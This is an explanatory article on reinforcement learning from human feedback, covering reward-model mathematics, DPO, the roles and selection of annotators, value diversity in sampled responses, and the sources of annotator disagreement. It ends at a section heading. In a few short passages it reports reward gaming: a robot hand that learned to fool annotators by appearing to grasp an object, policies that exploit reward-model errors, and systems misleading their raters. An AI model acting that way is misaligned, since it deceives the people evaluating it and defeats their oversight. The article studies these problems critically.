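# Learning from Human Feedback: Annotator Disagreement, Types of Feedback and the Limits of Preference

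## How human comparisons become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but a likely continuation of a question is often a poor answer to it. Developers therefore collect pairwise comparisons, in which people called annotators see two responses to the same prompt and judge which is better.

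The method exists because the goal is hard to write down. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that turns behaviour into a number for the system to maximise. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward function would be for a household robot, and point out that systems trained on a badly specified one tend to exploit its loopholes. Judging behaviour is much easier than defining or demonstrating it. Two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017) popularised the present form of the method, with tests on simulated robots and Atari games. A training run on 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of human work, or roughly $36 at the US minimum wage.

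*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) applied the method to general requests, producing models called InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

That success left four questions open. Whose judgments should a developer collect, and how much authority should those judgments have? What should happen when annotators disagree? Do other types of feedback give a system more information than a choice between two responses? What can't a record of preferences express, however long it is? The answers depend on details of the procedure that are easy to miss in a summary.

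### From a choice to a score

Suppose a user writes that a landlord is keeping the deposit because of scuffed paint, and asks what to do. Response A explains that ordinary wear often does not count as damage and drafts a letter. Response B only advises the user to see a lawyer. An annotator picks A. The dataset gains one record with the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. The record does not include why the annotator chose A or whether the choice was close.

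Developers often gather several comparisons at once by having annotators rank responses. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Those pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them into the data as separate examples, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt together.

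The reward model is the learned function that replaces the missing reward formula. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number, $r(x,y)$. Since annotators never supply such numbers, the developer needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

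The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the two scores matters. Training then looks for scores under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss, averaged over all comparisons:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

| Score gap in favour of A | Probability that an annotator chooses A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
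|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A large score gap in the wrong direction raises the loss far more than an equally large gap in the right direction lowers it. If 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(73/27), or about 0.99. If all 100 choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only the limits of the network and the training run stop the gap from growing further. The size of the gap thus depends on how often people choose A, which need not match how much better they think A is.

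The comparisons leave two things about the scores undetermined. Adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes no gap, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that it also leaves the best policy unchanged. The other loose end is the unit of measurement. Let $u$ stand for utility, a number for how good a response is for one person, and let $\beta$ (beta) measure how sharply that person's choices follow utility:

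$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[u(A)-u(B)]\big)$$

The person chooses at random when $\beta = 0$ and picks the better response almost every time when $\beta$ is very large. The reward model can learn only the product of $\beta$ and the utility gap. If the person picks A 73% of the time, for example, the utility gap could be 1 with $\beta = 1$ or 0.5 with $\beta = 2$. Developers seldom know $\beta$. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, gives the learner no information about how irrational or biased its teacher is, and acknowledges that this can lead to poor inferences about the teacher's preferences.

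### From a score to a policy

The last step changes the language model itself. In this setting, the model is called a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well.

Without a limit, this goes wrong. The reward model has learned from comparisons between responses that earlier versions of the model wrote. On text unlike those responses its scores are guesses, and a policy under strong pressure to score well will sooner or later produce text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it was before preference training. The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise

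$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The weight $\lambda$ (lambda) sets how strongly divergence is penalized. Many papers call this weight $\beta$, which is easily confused with the $\beta$ used for the sharpness of a person's choices. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety in the responses, which might otherwise collapse to a few high-scoring answers.

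The policy that maximises this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Take the deposit question again and pretend that A and B are the only possible responses. Let the reference policy give A with probability 30%, and let A lead by one point in score. With $\lambda = 1$ the trained policy gives A 54% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the figure is 76%, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 99.99%. In that last case a lead that reflects 73 votes out of 100 has become near certainty, and the response that 27 annotators preferred has all but vanished. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, make the same point in general terms: an error in combining judgments that looks minor in the reward model can grow large in the policy.

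Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Solving the equation above for the reward gives $\lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two responses to one prompt that term cancels, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

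$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}|x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}|x)}\right)$$

In the deposit example with $\lambda = 1$, A rises from 30% to 54% and B falls from 70% to 46%, and the expression in the large brackets equals 1, the original score gap. DPO replaces two stages with one supervised training run, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) counts as a large reduction in complexity. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the older procedure on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumptions about annotators.

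### What the procedure takes for granted about people

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard framework as starting from a human with "desires consistent with some reward function". That phrase contains several claims, each of them disputed.

One assumption is that the annotator prefers one of the two responses. A forced choice, which doesn't allow the answer "neither", records a choice even when the annotator has no preference. Casper and colleagues note that annotators are often paid per example, which gives them a reason to cut corners. A random choice looks the same in the data as a considered judgment.

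The procedure also assumes that annotators' answers reflect what they want. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which annotators watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight, and their answers rewarded it because it appeared to be grasping the object. A similar problem can arise with text, since an annotator who knows no tenancy law may choose the deposit advice that sounds more confident.

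The method also assumes that all annotators share one scale of value. Halpern and colleagues write that it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. In the deposit example, the 73 choices out of 100 for A could come from 100 people who all find A somewhat better and err 27% of the time, or from 73 people who firmly want the letter and 27 who firmly want the referral. Both groups produce the same data and therefore the same reward model. With the second group, fitting scores settles a dispute, and Halpern and colleagues show that it then behaves much like the Borda count, an old voting rule. Disagreement is common enough for this difference to matter, since the annotators who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

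Finally, the procedure equates satisfying the recorded preference with reaching the goal. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that this did not hold for InstructGPT. They told annotators to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because these were what the researchers really cared about. The annotators also had to infer what the users who wrote the prompts wanted. The researchers describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the annotators and themselves.

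A defender of the method can answer that an approximation may be useful without being accurate in every detail, and the InstructGPT experiments give this some support. Annotators who had supplied no training data preferred the InstructGPT models to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. The researchers also split the annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four of them. These models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small drop suggests that one scale works fairly well for everyday requests. But the new annotators came from the same vendors as the original ones, and Ouyang and colleagues left open how the models would perform with broader groups of users or on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

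### The 2023 list of problems, and practice in 2026

Casper and colleagues gathered such objections into a catalogue that later work still uses as a guide. It was written when discussion centred on GPT-4 and Llama 2-Chat, and is now best read as history. The catalogue groups problems by whether they arise in the human feedback, the reward model or the policy. It also separates tractable problems, such as choosing representative annotators, from fundamental ones, such as people's inability to judge very difficult work and a system's ability to mislead the people who rate it. Better practice within RLHF could address the tractable problems, while the fundamental ones require a different method or other safeguards. Casper and colleagues say the line between the two classes is not sharp, and several of the disputes about preferences concern where to draw it.

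In 2023, RLHF could be described as the central method for fine-tuning leading language models. Human comparisons are now used alongside two other sources of reward. Where a task has a checkable answer, a program can run tests on a piece of code or compare a result with the known solution. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists such "verifier-based objectives" next to rewards from preferences. A language model can also replace the annotator and choose between responses according to written principles.

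Anthropic has described part of how it trains its Claude models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the techniques used. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that crowd workers still help to improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says that the later stages of training aim for behaviour in line with Claude's constitution, a written statement of values, so human choices only partly define the training target.

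Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", feedback that users send through thumbs buttons, and synthetic data from other models. It does not state how much of the preference data came from people, and the system cards' accounts of training give no proportions. So a leading developer still uses human comparisons, but their share of the training signal is not public. One company's documents are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

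Tests for reward models show a similar mixture. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) tabulates several by the source of their correct answers. JudgeBench (October 2024) relies on verifiable correctness alone, while the second version of RewardBench (June 2025) combines verifiable correctness with human labels and the verdicts of an AI judge. These tests are used for evaluation, and a developer's training data may be quite different.

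Halpern and colleagues observe that disagreement persists when an AI judge replaces annotators, because the judge's constitution combines people's views about principles, and someone must still decide what to do when those principles conflict.

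## Whose judgments are collected, and with what standing

The right choice of annotators for collecting comparisons depends on what they are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that engineers often treat as one. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their verdict gives the developer a reason to act even if it persuades nobody.

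When an annotator and a designer disagree, the annotator's role determines how the designer should respond. If the annotator's job is to extend the designer's judgment, the annotator has made a mistake and the designer can correct it. If the annotator supplies evidence, the designer has to take the answer into account, though better evidence may outweigh it. If the annotator has authority, the designer should normally follow the verdict even if it seems wrong.

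### What each role requires of the developer

A developer who wants to extend the designers' judgment should recruit people likely to judge as the designers would. The question can refer openly to the designers' rules, for example "Which best fits company policy?" To check the work, the designers label some examples themselves and drop annotators whose answers differ too much from those labels. A majority vote is usually enough to combine the answers, since any departure from the designers' judgment is an error. Coyne notes that, on this view, complaints that a pool is unrepresentative are misplaced, because it would be expected to resemble the designers.

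Evidence about a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, should come from people with relevant knowledge, in response to a question that draws on it, such as "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" Agreement between annotators is a sensible check, because people judging the same fact should tend to give the same answer. Condorcet's jury theorem also supports majority voting here. If 25 annotators judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 85% of the time, but this falls to about 15% if each is right only 40% of the time, and adding more annotators like these lowers it further.

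Variety among annotators also matters for questions of fact. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. People whom a response would harm may notice harm that others miss. For this purpose, the pool needs a wide range of people, but it need not be proportional to the population.

Collecting evidence about community opinion is like running a poll. The developer can draw a representative sample of the community or recruit people who are good at judging its views. Members of a sample can answer for themselves, while the recruits need a question about the community, such as "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" A divided community should produce divided answers, so neither the designers' labels nor agreement between annotators is a proper check, and the developer should keep the percentage who answered yes instead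 of reducing it to a single yes or no.

If annotators are to have authority, random and representative selection matters most, because their standing depends on it. The question should make clear what the answer will do, as in "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" Agreement among annotators is again the wrong check. Combining their answers becomes a question of fairness. Coyne takes majority rule as a starting point, particularly where the same people vote on many matters and the losers of one vote can win another. A minority that loses every time has a stronger complaint, and its answers may deserve extra weight.

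### Is this output offensive?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a verse from a popular song. The verse contains a slur, and the chatbot quotes it in full. Of 100 annotators, 40 object to the response.

| Role of the annotators | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check | What the 40 objections mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People who matched the designers' rulings on earlier cases | Does this break our policy on offensive language? | Compare with labels by the designers | Some annotators misread the policy, and the designers can say which |
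| Evidence about a fact | People who know how the word is used and whom it hurts | Given what you know, does this use demean anyone? | Look for agreement | It probably does not, if annotators are independent and better than chance |
| Evidence about community opinion | A random sample of the community | Do you find this offensive? | Check the quality of the sample | About 40% of the community finds it offensive, give or take ten points |
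| Authority | A random sample whose verdict the developer has agreed to follow | Is this offensive enough that the system should not produce it? | Check that selection and voting were fair | Under majority rule, the system may go on quoting such verses |

In practice the four questions would not all get 40 objections, because a person can find the verse offensive and still want the chatbot to quote it on request. A bare instruction such as "Evaluate whether this output is offensive" fits every role, so annotators have to guess which question they are answering. The dataset then mixes guesses about company policy with personal reactions and reports of public opinion. Coyne calls this "fragmentation" and suggests it may explain some of the low agreement between annotators in published work.

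For offensiveness, Coyne favours treating annotators' answers as evidence of community opinion, because community standards settle what counts as offensive. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral is largely for the company to decide, so there annotators can extend the designers' judgment. Political controversies call for giving annotators authority over questions such as whether a system should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne argues that the choice between answering and refusing needs democratic input. The risk is that a representative panel could vote to have the system withhold a plain fact.

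A developer who accepted all this would need several annotation procedures, each with its own annotator pool and wording, while many now use only one. That would cost more, and someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each procedure's results when they conflict. Coyne leaves this question open, but points out that a single reward score already contains an unstated weighting.

### Can annotators have authority?

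According to Coyne, annotators have authority over a company's product only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the company consents to their having this authority, which it seldom does explicitly. Taking an annotation job is not enough by itself. When both conditions are met, the annotators form a kind of "mini-legislature".

Coyne uses "authority" to mean only the ability to give others reasons that are somewhat binding whether or not the person giving them is right. This need not involve commands, so Coyne argues that the word can apply to people rating text on a screen, even if it seems better suited to parents and courts.

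Another objection is that annotators, who are usually asked which response is more helpful or less harmful, seem to be giving testimony. Testimony gives the developer a reason to believe the annotators, but not a reason to obey them. Coyne answers that many tasks are so open-ended, and many cases so hard, that there is little to testify about. An annotator who says only which response she prefers need not be reporting any fact. This reply works well for bare preferences but less well for questions about harm, where annotators can be mistaken.

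The most practical objection is that designers control the annotators' work. They choose the values, write the instructions and decide how to combine the answers. Coyne points to governments, which set up independent agencies and then keep out of their decisions. A company could in principle do the same. But an agency usually has a legal basis that its government cannot quietly ignore, whereas a company that dislikes its annotators' judgments can discard the data without telling anyone outside.

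Some combinations of roles make no sense. A developer cannot give annotators authority and also remove them for disagreeing with the designers, because that authority comes from their independence. Extension and evidence usually conflict as well, unless the designers' aim is to track a fact or the community's view. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund's comparison with juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are randomly chosen.

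A company may also present its annotators as experts or representatives while keeping the power to overrule them. Coyne calls this misattribution and warns that it can make the annotators, rather than the company, appear responsible for harm. If the company instead says openly that the annotators are extending its designers' judgment, it is clear who is responsible.

### The pools behind early RLHF

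The first developers mostly extended their own judgment or relied loosely on that of their annotators. OpenAI's InstructGPT team screened applicants for its pool of about 40 contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. According to Coyne, applicants who agreed less than 75% of the time faced a "soft" rejection. The team also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech for different groups, which makes more sense if annotators are meant to supply evidence of their own.

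Anthropic took another approach in its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant. Coyne reports that it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this as evidence because Anthropic hoped for the wisdom of a crowd. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta, counts only 115 annotators behind the 169,352 comparisons in Anthropic's public dataset, and 28 of them made most of the judgments. Each prompt went to a single annotator, so the data cannot show whether two people would have chosen differently.

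PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, was designed to break with this pattern. It records the choices of 1,500 people and keeps each person's answers separate. The annotators wrote their own prompts, focusing on subjects where values differ, and chose between responses from 21 language models. A subset of 473 people from the United States and the United Kingdom is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

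PRISM also has limits. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in it, with a median of 19 per person, and only 1% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Each prompt again has only one annotator.

### When the options hide the differences

Even a perfectly chosen pool of annotators can judge only the responses it is shown. Suppose a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One annotator would like an answer that draws on religious faith, and another would like secular comfort. If the language model generates four secular answers, each annotator picks one of them, and the data don't record this difference.

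Zhang and colleagues investigated how often this happens, using two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, with secular-rational values. The other contrasts survival values, which stress economic and physical security, with self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance.

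The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 from each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. Each participant saw 20 of 60 prompts on everyday matters such as travel, writing and advice, and chose between four responses to each. Three responses were selected to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balanced position, and the fourth was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model.

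The researchers gave 1 point for choosing the secular-rational or self-expression response, 0.5 for the balanced response and 0 for the traditional or survival response. They averaged each person's points to get a score on each dimension. In every country, scores spread widely around the middle, and the five national distributions looked much alike. On everyday prompts, then, the main differences were within countries. A developer who added more nationalities without looking for varied opinions within each would miss much of this variation.

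The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of the people scored at least that high on both. Models varied more when answering in Hindi, and some moved towards traditional and survival values.

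The 41% is a rough figure, partly because the analysis leaves out every occasion on which a participant chose the ordinary Llama answer. These made up 61% of choices in the United States and 35% in India. Zhang and colleagues excluded them because the ordinary answer usually resembled one of the other options and would have tilted the scores. When they are included, people's choices lean towards self-expression, though many participants in each country still fall on the survival side. The popularity of the ordinary answer shows that a large part of the public is often content with what models already write, perhaps because that answer was better written than the others.

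The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of a participant's 20 prompts concerned the two dimensions, and with 61% of choices excluded, an average American has five or six left, or around three per dimension. If people picked at random among the three remaining options on three prompts, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, so chance alone would scatter them widely. Each model's score averages many more prompts, which makes the models look more tightly bunched by comparison but doesn't explain why they lean in one direction.

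A separate measurement avoids the problem because it concerns only the responses. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four responses and counted how often a set contained at least one with a given value. When they drew each response independently from the same model, 15% of sets included a traditional response and 30% included a survival response, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random, did not reliably help, and it changed the wording more than the values.

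Independent draws are an inefficient way to find a rare kind of answer. If a model writes a traditional response 4% of the time, the chance of at least one in four draws is $1-0.96^4$, or about 15%. Reaching 60% would take 23 draws, far more than an annotator can compare. The alternative is what Zhang and colleagues call negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. They do this by instructing one model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither.

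For example, GPT-4o answered the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times independently, and each answer began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When the model wrote four answers together, one offered a friendly break, one proposed talking through the unfinished task, one suggested working for five minutes first, and one said that life is not all about productivity.

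The researchers next tested whether the choice of candidate responses affects what training can achieve. They took PRISM's prompts and prepared three sets of responses: independent draws from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and deliberately different responses from Llama 3.3. An AI judge then picked the response closest to a target value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained models on those choices. The figures below are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised training and DPO. They show how often the judge found the trained model's responses closer to the target than the original model's, so 50% means training changed nothing.

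| Target value | Independent draws, one model | PRISM's responses, 21 models | Deliberately different, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Responses from 21 models did little better than independent draws from a single model, because the models resemble each other. Across the three methods that retrain a model, deliberately different responses gave rates between 55% and 96%. When Zhang and colleagues put examples in the smaller model's prompt without retraining it, the rate for survival values was 43%, compared with 49% for PRISM's original responses. This result is an exception to their claim that the gain holds for every method and value.

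The judge agreed with human labels on 86% of test comparisons for one dimension and 78% for the other. These errors matter less because the same judge chose the training data and scored the results, so the experiment tests whether a model can learn the judge's preferences, whatever they are. Zhang and colleagues consider their evidence that ordinary sampling hides broad differences in values stronger than their evidence for the remedy, because they tested the remedy only on these two dimensions. The remedy also depends on how the model represents diverse values, so it will still miss any view that the model represents only as a caricature or not at all.

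### The Community Alignment annotators

Zhang and colleagues used the new sampling method to build Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. The comparisons come from 3,603 annotators whom a data-labelling company hired in 2025, not from the 15,000 survey participants. About two thirds are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can observe their disagreement. The instructions told annotators to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value, which is the opposite of asking them to extend the designers' judgment.

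The project also shows how hard it is to recruit a representative group, even with money and effort. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that many needed help by video call. France, India and Italy have little or no official data on ethnicity, so the researchers used substitutes such as immigration status. The instructions were in English, and auditors had to read the annotators' explanations to check quality, so all annotators had to know some English. This requirement excluded some of the people whose views the project wanted.

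To correct the imbalance, the researchers selected 2,215 annotators who roughly match their countries' populations by age, gender and ethnicity. They warn that even this group is not fully representative, since it does not match on education or politics. Among American annotators, balancing the demographics slightly widened the political gap. In the full American pool, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning, compared with 34% and 15% in the balanced group.

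### Does it matter who rates?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied how differences between raters affect the trained model. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany, through Prolific, a platform for research participants. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. The researchers generated the responses with a model without safety filtering, sometimes telling it to answer as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. People who rated the same response gave different scores in about 85% of cases.

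Some of the differences were demographic. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness and 58% higher on sensitivity than White participants did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher on emotional awareness and 27.9% higher on sensitivity than liberals did, though the abstract gives 27.9% as the figure for emotional awareness. Participants aged 51 to 60 rated the responses 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity or helpfulness. The percentages are not differences in average score, because they come from an ordinal regression, which models how likely people are to choose higher or lower categories.

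Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the ratings of one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White and Black raters' ratings differed by 0.046. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The researchers describe these differences as roughly three to five percentage points. Training a model on ratings of one quality did not significantly change its score on the other.

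These effects are small, and the comparison by ethnicity depends on only 138 Black participants. Members of the same group also often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment is based on the premise that people differ about what emotional awareness is, yet a single AI judge scored every model on it. That judge agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but a higher score may mean only that a group's taste is closer to the judge's.

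In a separate experiment, Ali and colleagues varied how they handled several ratings of the same response and measured the change in toxicity after training. More negative numbers mean a larger reduction in toxicity.

| Ratings kept for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

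Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings, which also hides who dissented, worked almost as well as keeping them all, so keeping the strength of people's judgments may matter more than keeping minority views separate. Unanimous ratings may have given poor results for lack of data, since only about 15% of the responses had no disagreement.

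The rating scale also affected the results. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 when the researchers merged the ratings into three categories and 0.198 when they merged them into two. The two-category version also had fewer ratings to train on because they dropped neutral answers. In another test, they trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together and compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. Rating format and training method affected the results more than the choice of demographic group did.

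### What developers have disclosed

To judge whose preferences a model reflects, outsiders need to know who rated its responses. In the Community Alignment paper, Meta's researchers report their annotators' age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics by country, as well as pay of $28 to $90 an hour. They also report removing more than 350 people who failed quality checks. These details describe an open research dataset, and Meta may use different people to train its products.

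Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 names crowd workers as a source of preference judgments. The term describes how these people were hired but leaves open whether they were asked to apply Anthropic's standards, give their own opinions or speak for the public. A reader needs to know which before deciding whether the workers were well chosen.

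## Noise, difference of view, or no preference: what disagreement means

When annotators give different answers to the same question, the developer can collect more votes, rewrite the question, keep both answers or discard the example. Which option makes sense depends on why the annotators differed. Suppose that, for the tenant whose landlord is keeping the deposit, 60 annotators choose response A, which includes a drafted letter, and 40 choose response B, which advises seeing a lawyer. The 40 votes for B could have at least six sources.

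| Source | In the deposit example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | An annotator skimmed A and missed the letter | More votes, better checks |
| Ambiguous task | The prompt leaves out how much money is at stake | A fuller prompt, or a system that asks |
| Different readings of a word | To some "helpful" means saving effort, to others it means preventing mistakes | A definition, or separate questions |
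| Stable difference of value | Some think people should settle such disputes themselves, others trust professionals | Keeping both views, or deciding openly between them |
| Preference made up on the spot | An annotator goes by whatever she notices first, such as length or tone | Asking in several ways |
| Non-attitude | An annotator has no preference but must click something | Letting her say so |

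Collecting more votes fixes only the first of these problems, and only if the errors aren't all in the same direction. But a forced choice records one vote for B in all six cases.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one that built Community Alignment) looked for causes of disagreement in existing preference datasets. Their taxonomy has ten categories in four classes: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and annotation errors. Disagreements about style might concern length or format, and those about refusals might concern whether the system should comply with a request. Only annotation errors fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise, and they found that much of the disagreement fell into the other classes.

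They also found that standard reward models are poor at separating responses that everyone prefers from responses that only a majority prefers. This is partly because, if a developer reduces each set of votes to its majority label, a vote of three to one and a vote of four to zero become the same training example. Keeping every vote would preserve that difference, but it wouldn't show why the annotators disagreed.

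The *Diverging Preferences* taxonomy describes what people disagreed about, mostly on the assumption that they had a preference. Survey researchers have doubted that assumption for sixty years.

### Answers without opinions

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences, applies survey research to annotation. It starts with the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was so low that many respondents seemed to be answering almost at random. Converse explained this by arguing that they had no opinion to report. Later work by Jon Krosnick suggested that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can change the distribution of answers a great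 deal.

A person with a constructed preference does judge the matter, but forms the judgment when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic and others collected evidence that this is common. People may choose option A over option B and then rate B higher. They respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, though the two are equivalent. The order of the options also affects their answers. John Zaller argued that people answer political questions by sampling from a mix of considerations, so they can answer the same question differently on another day without having changed their minds.

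A third finding, from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement), is that the same question can measure different things in different groups. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may answer perfectly consistently, and their disagreement is little evidence about their values. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repeating the question can't reveal this problem. A developer would have to compare how groups respond to particular items, or ask annotators in interviews how they understood the word.

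They therefore sort annotations into four types. Non-attitudes carry no information about values and should be excluded or given little weight. Constructed preferences carry some, and the questions used to elicit them should be improved. Measurement artifacts, such as a rating from someone who misunderstood the task, should be addressed by fixing the task. Genuine preferences can be used for training, and they can be recognised because they are stable over time and across wordings, fit the person's related attitudes and predict what the person does.

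The paper acknowledges that the analogy with opinion polls has limits. Two responses on a screen are more concrete than a question about foreign policy, and when one response is clearly better, most people can see it. The worry applies mainly to judgments about harm, neutrality or appropriateness.

### The consistency tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

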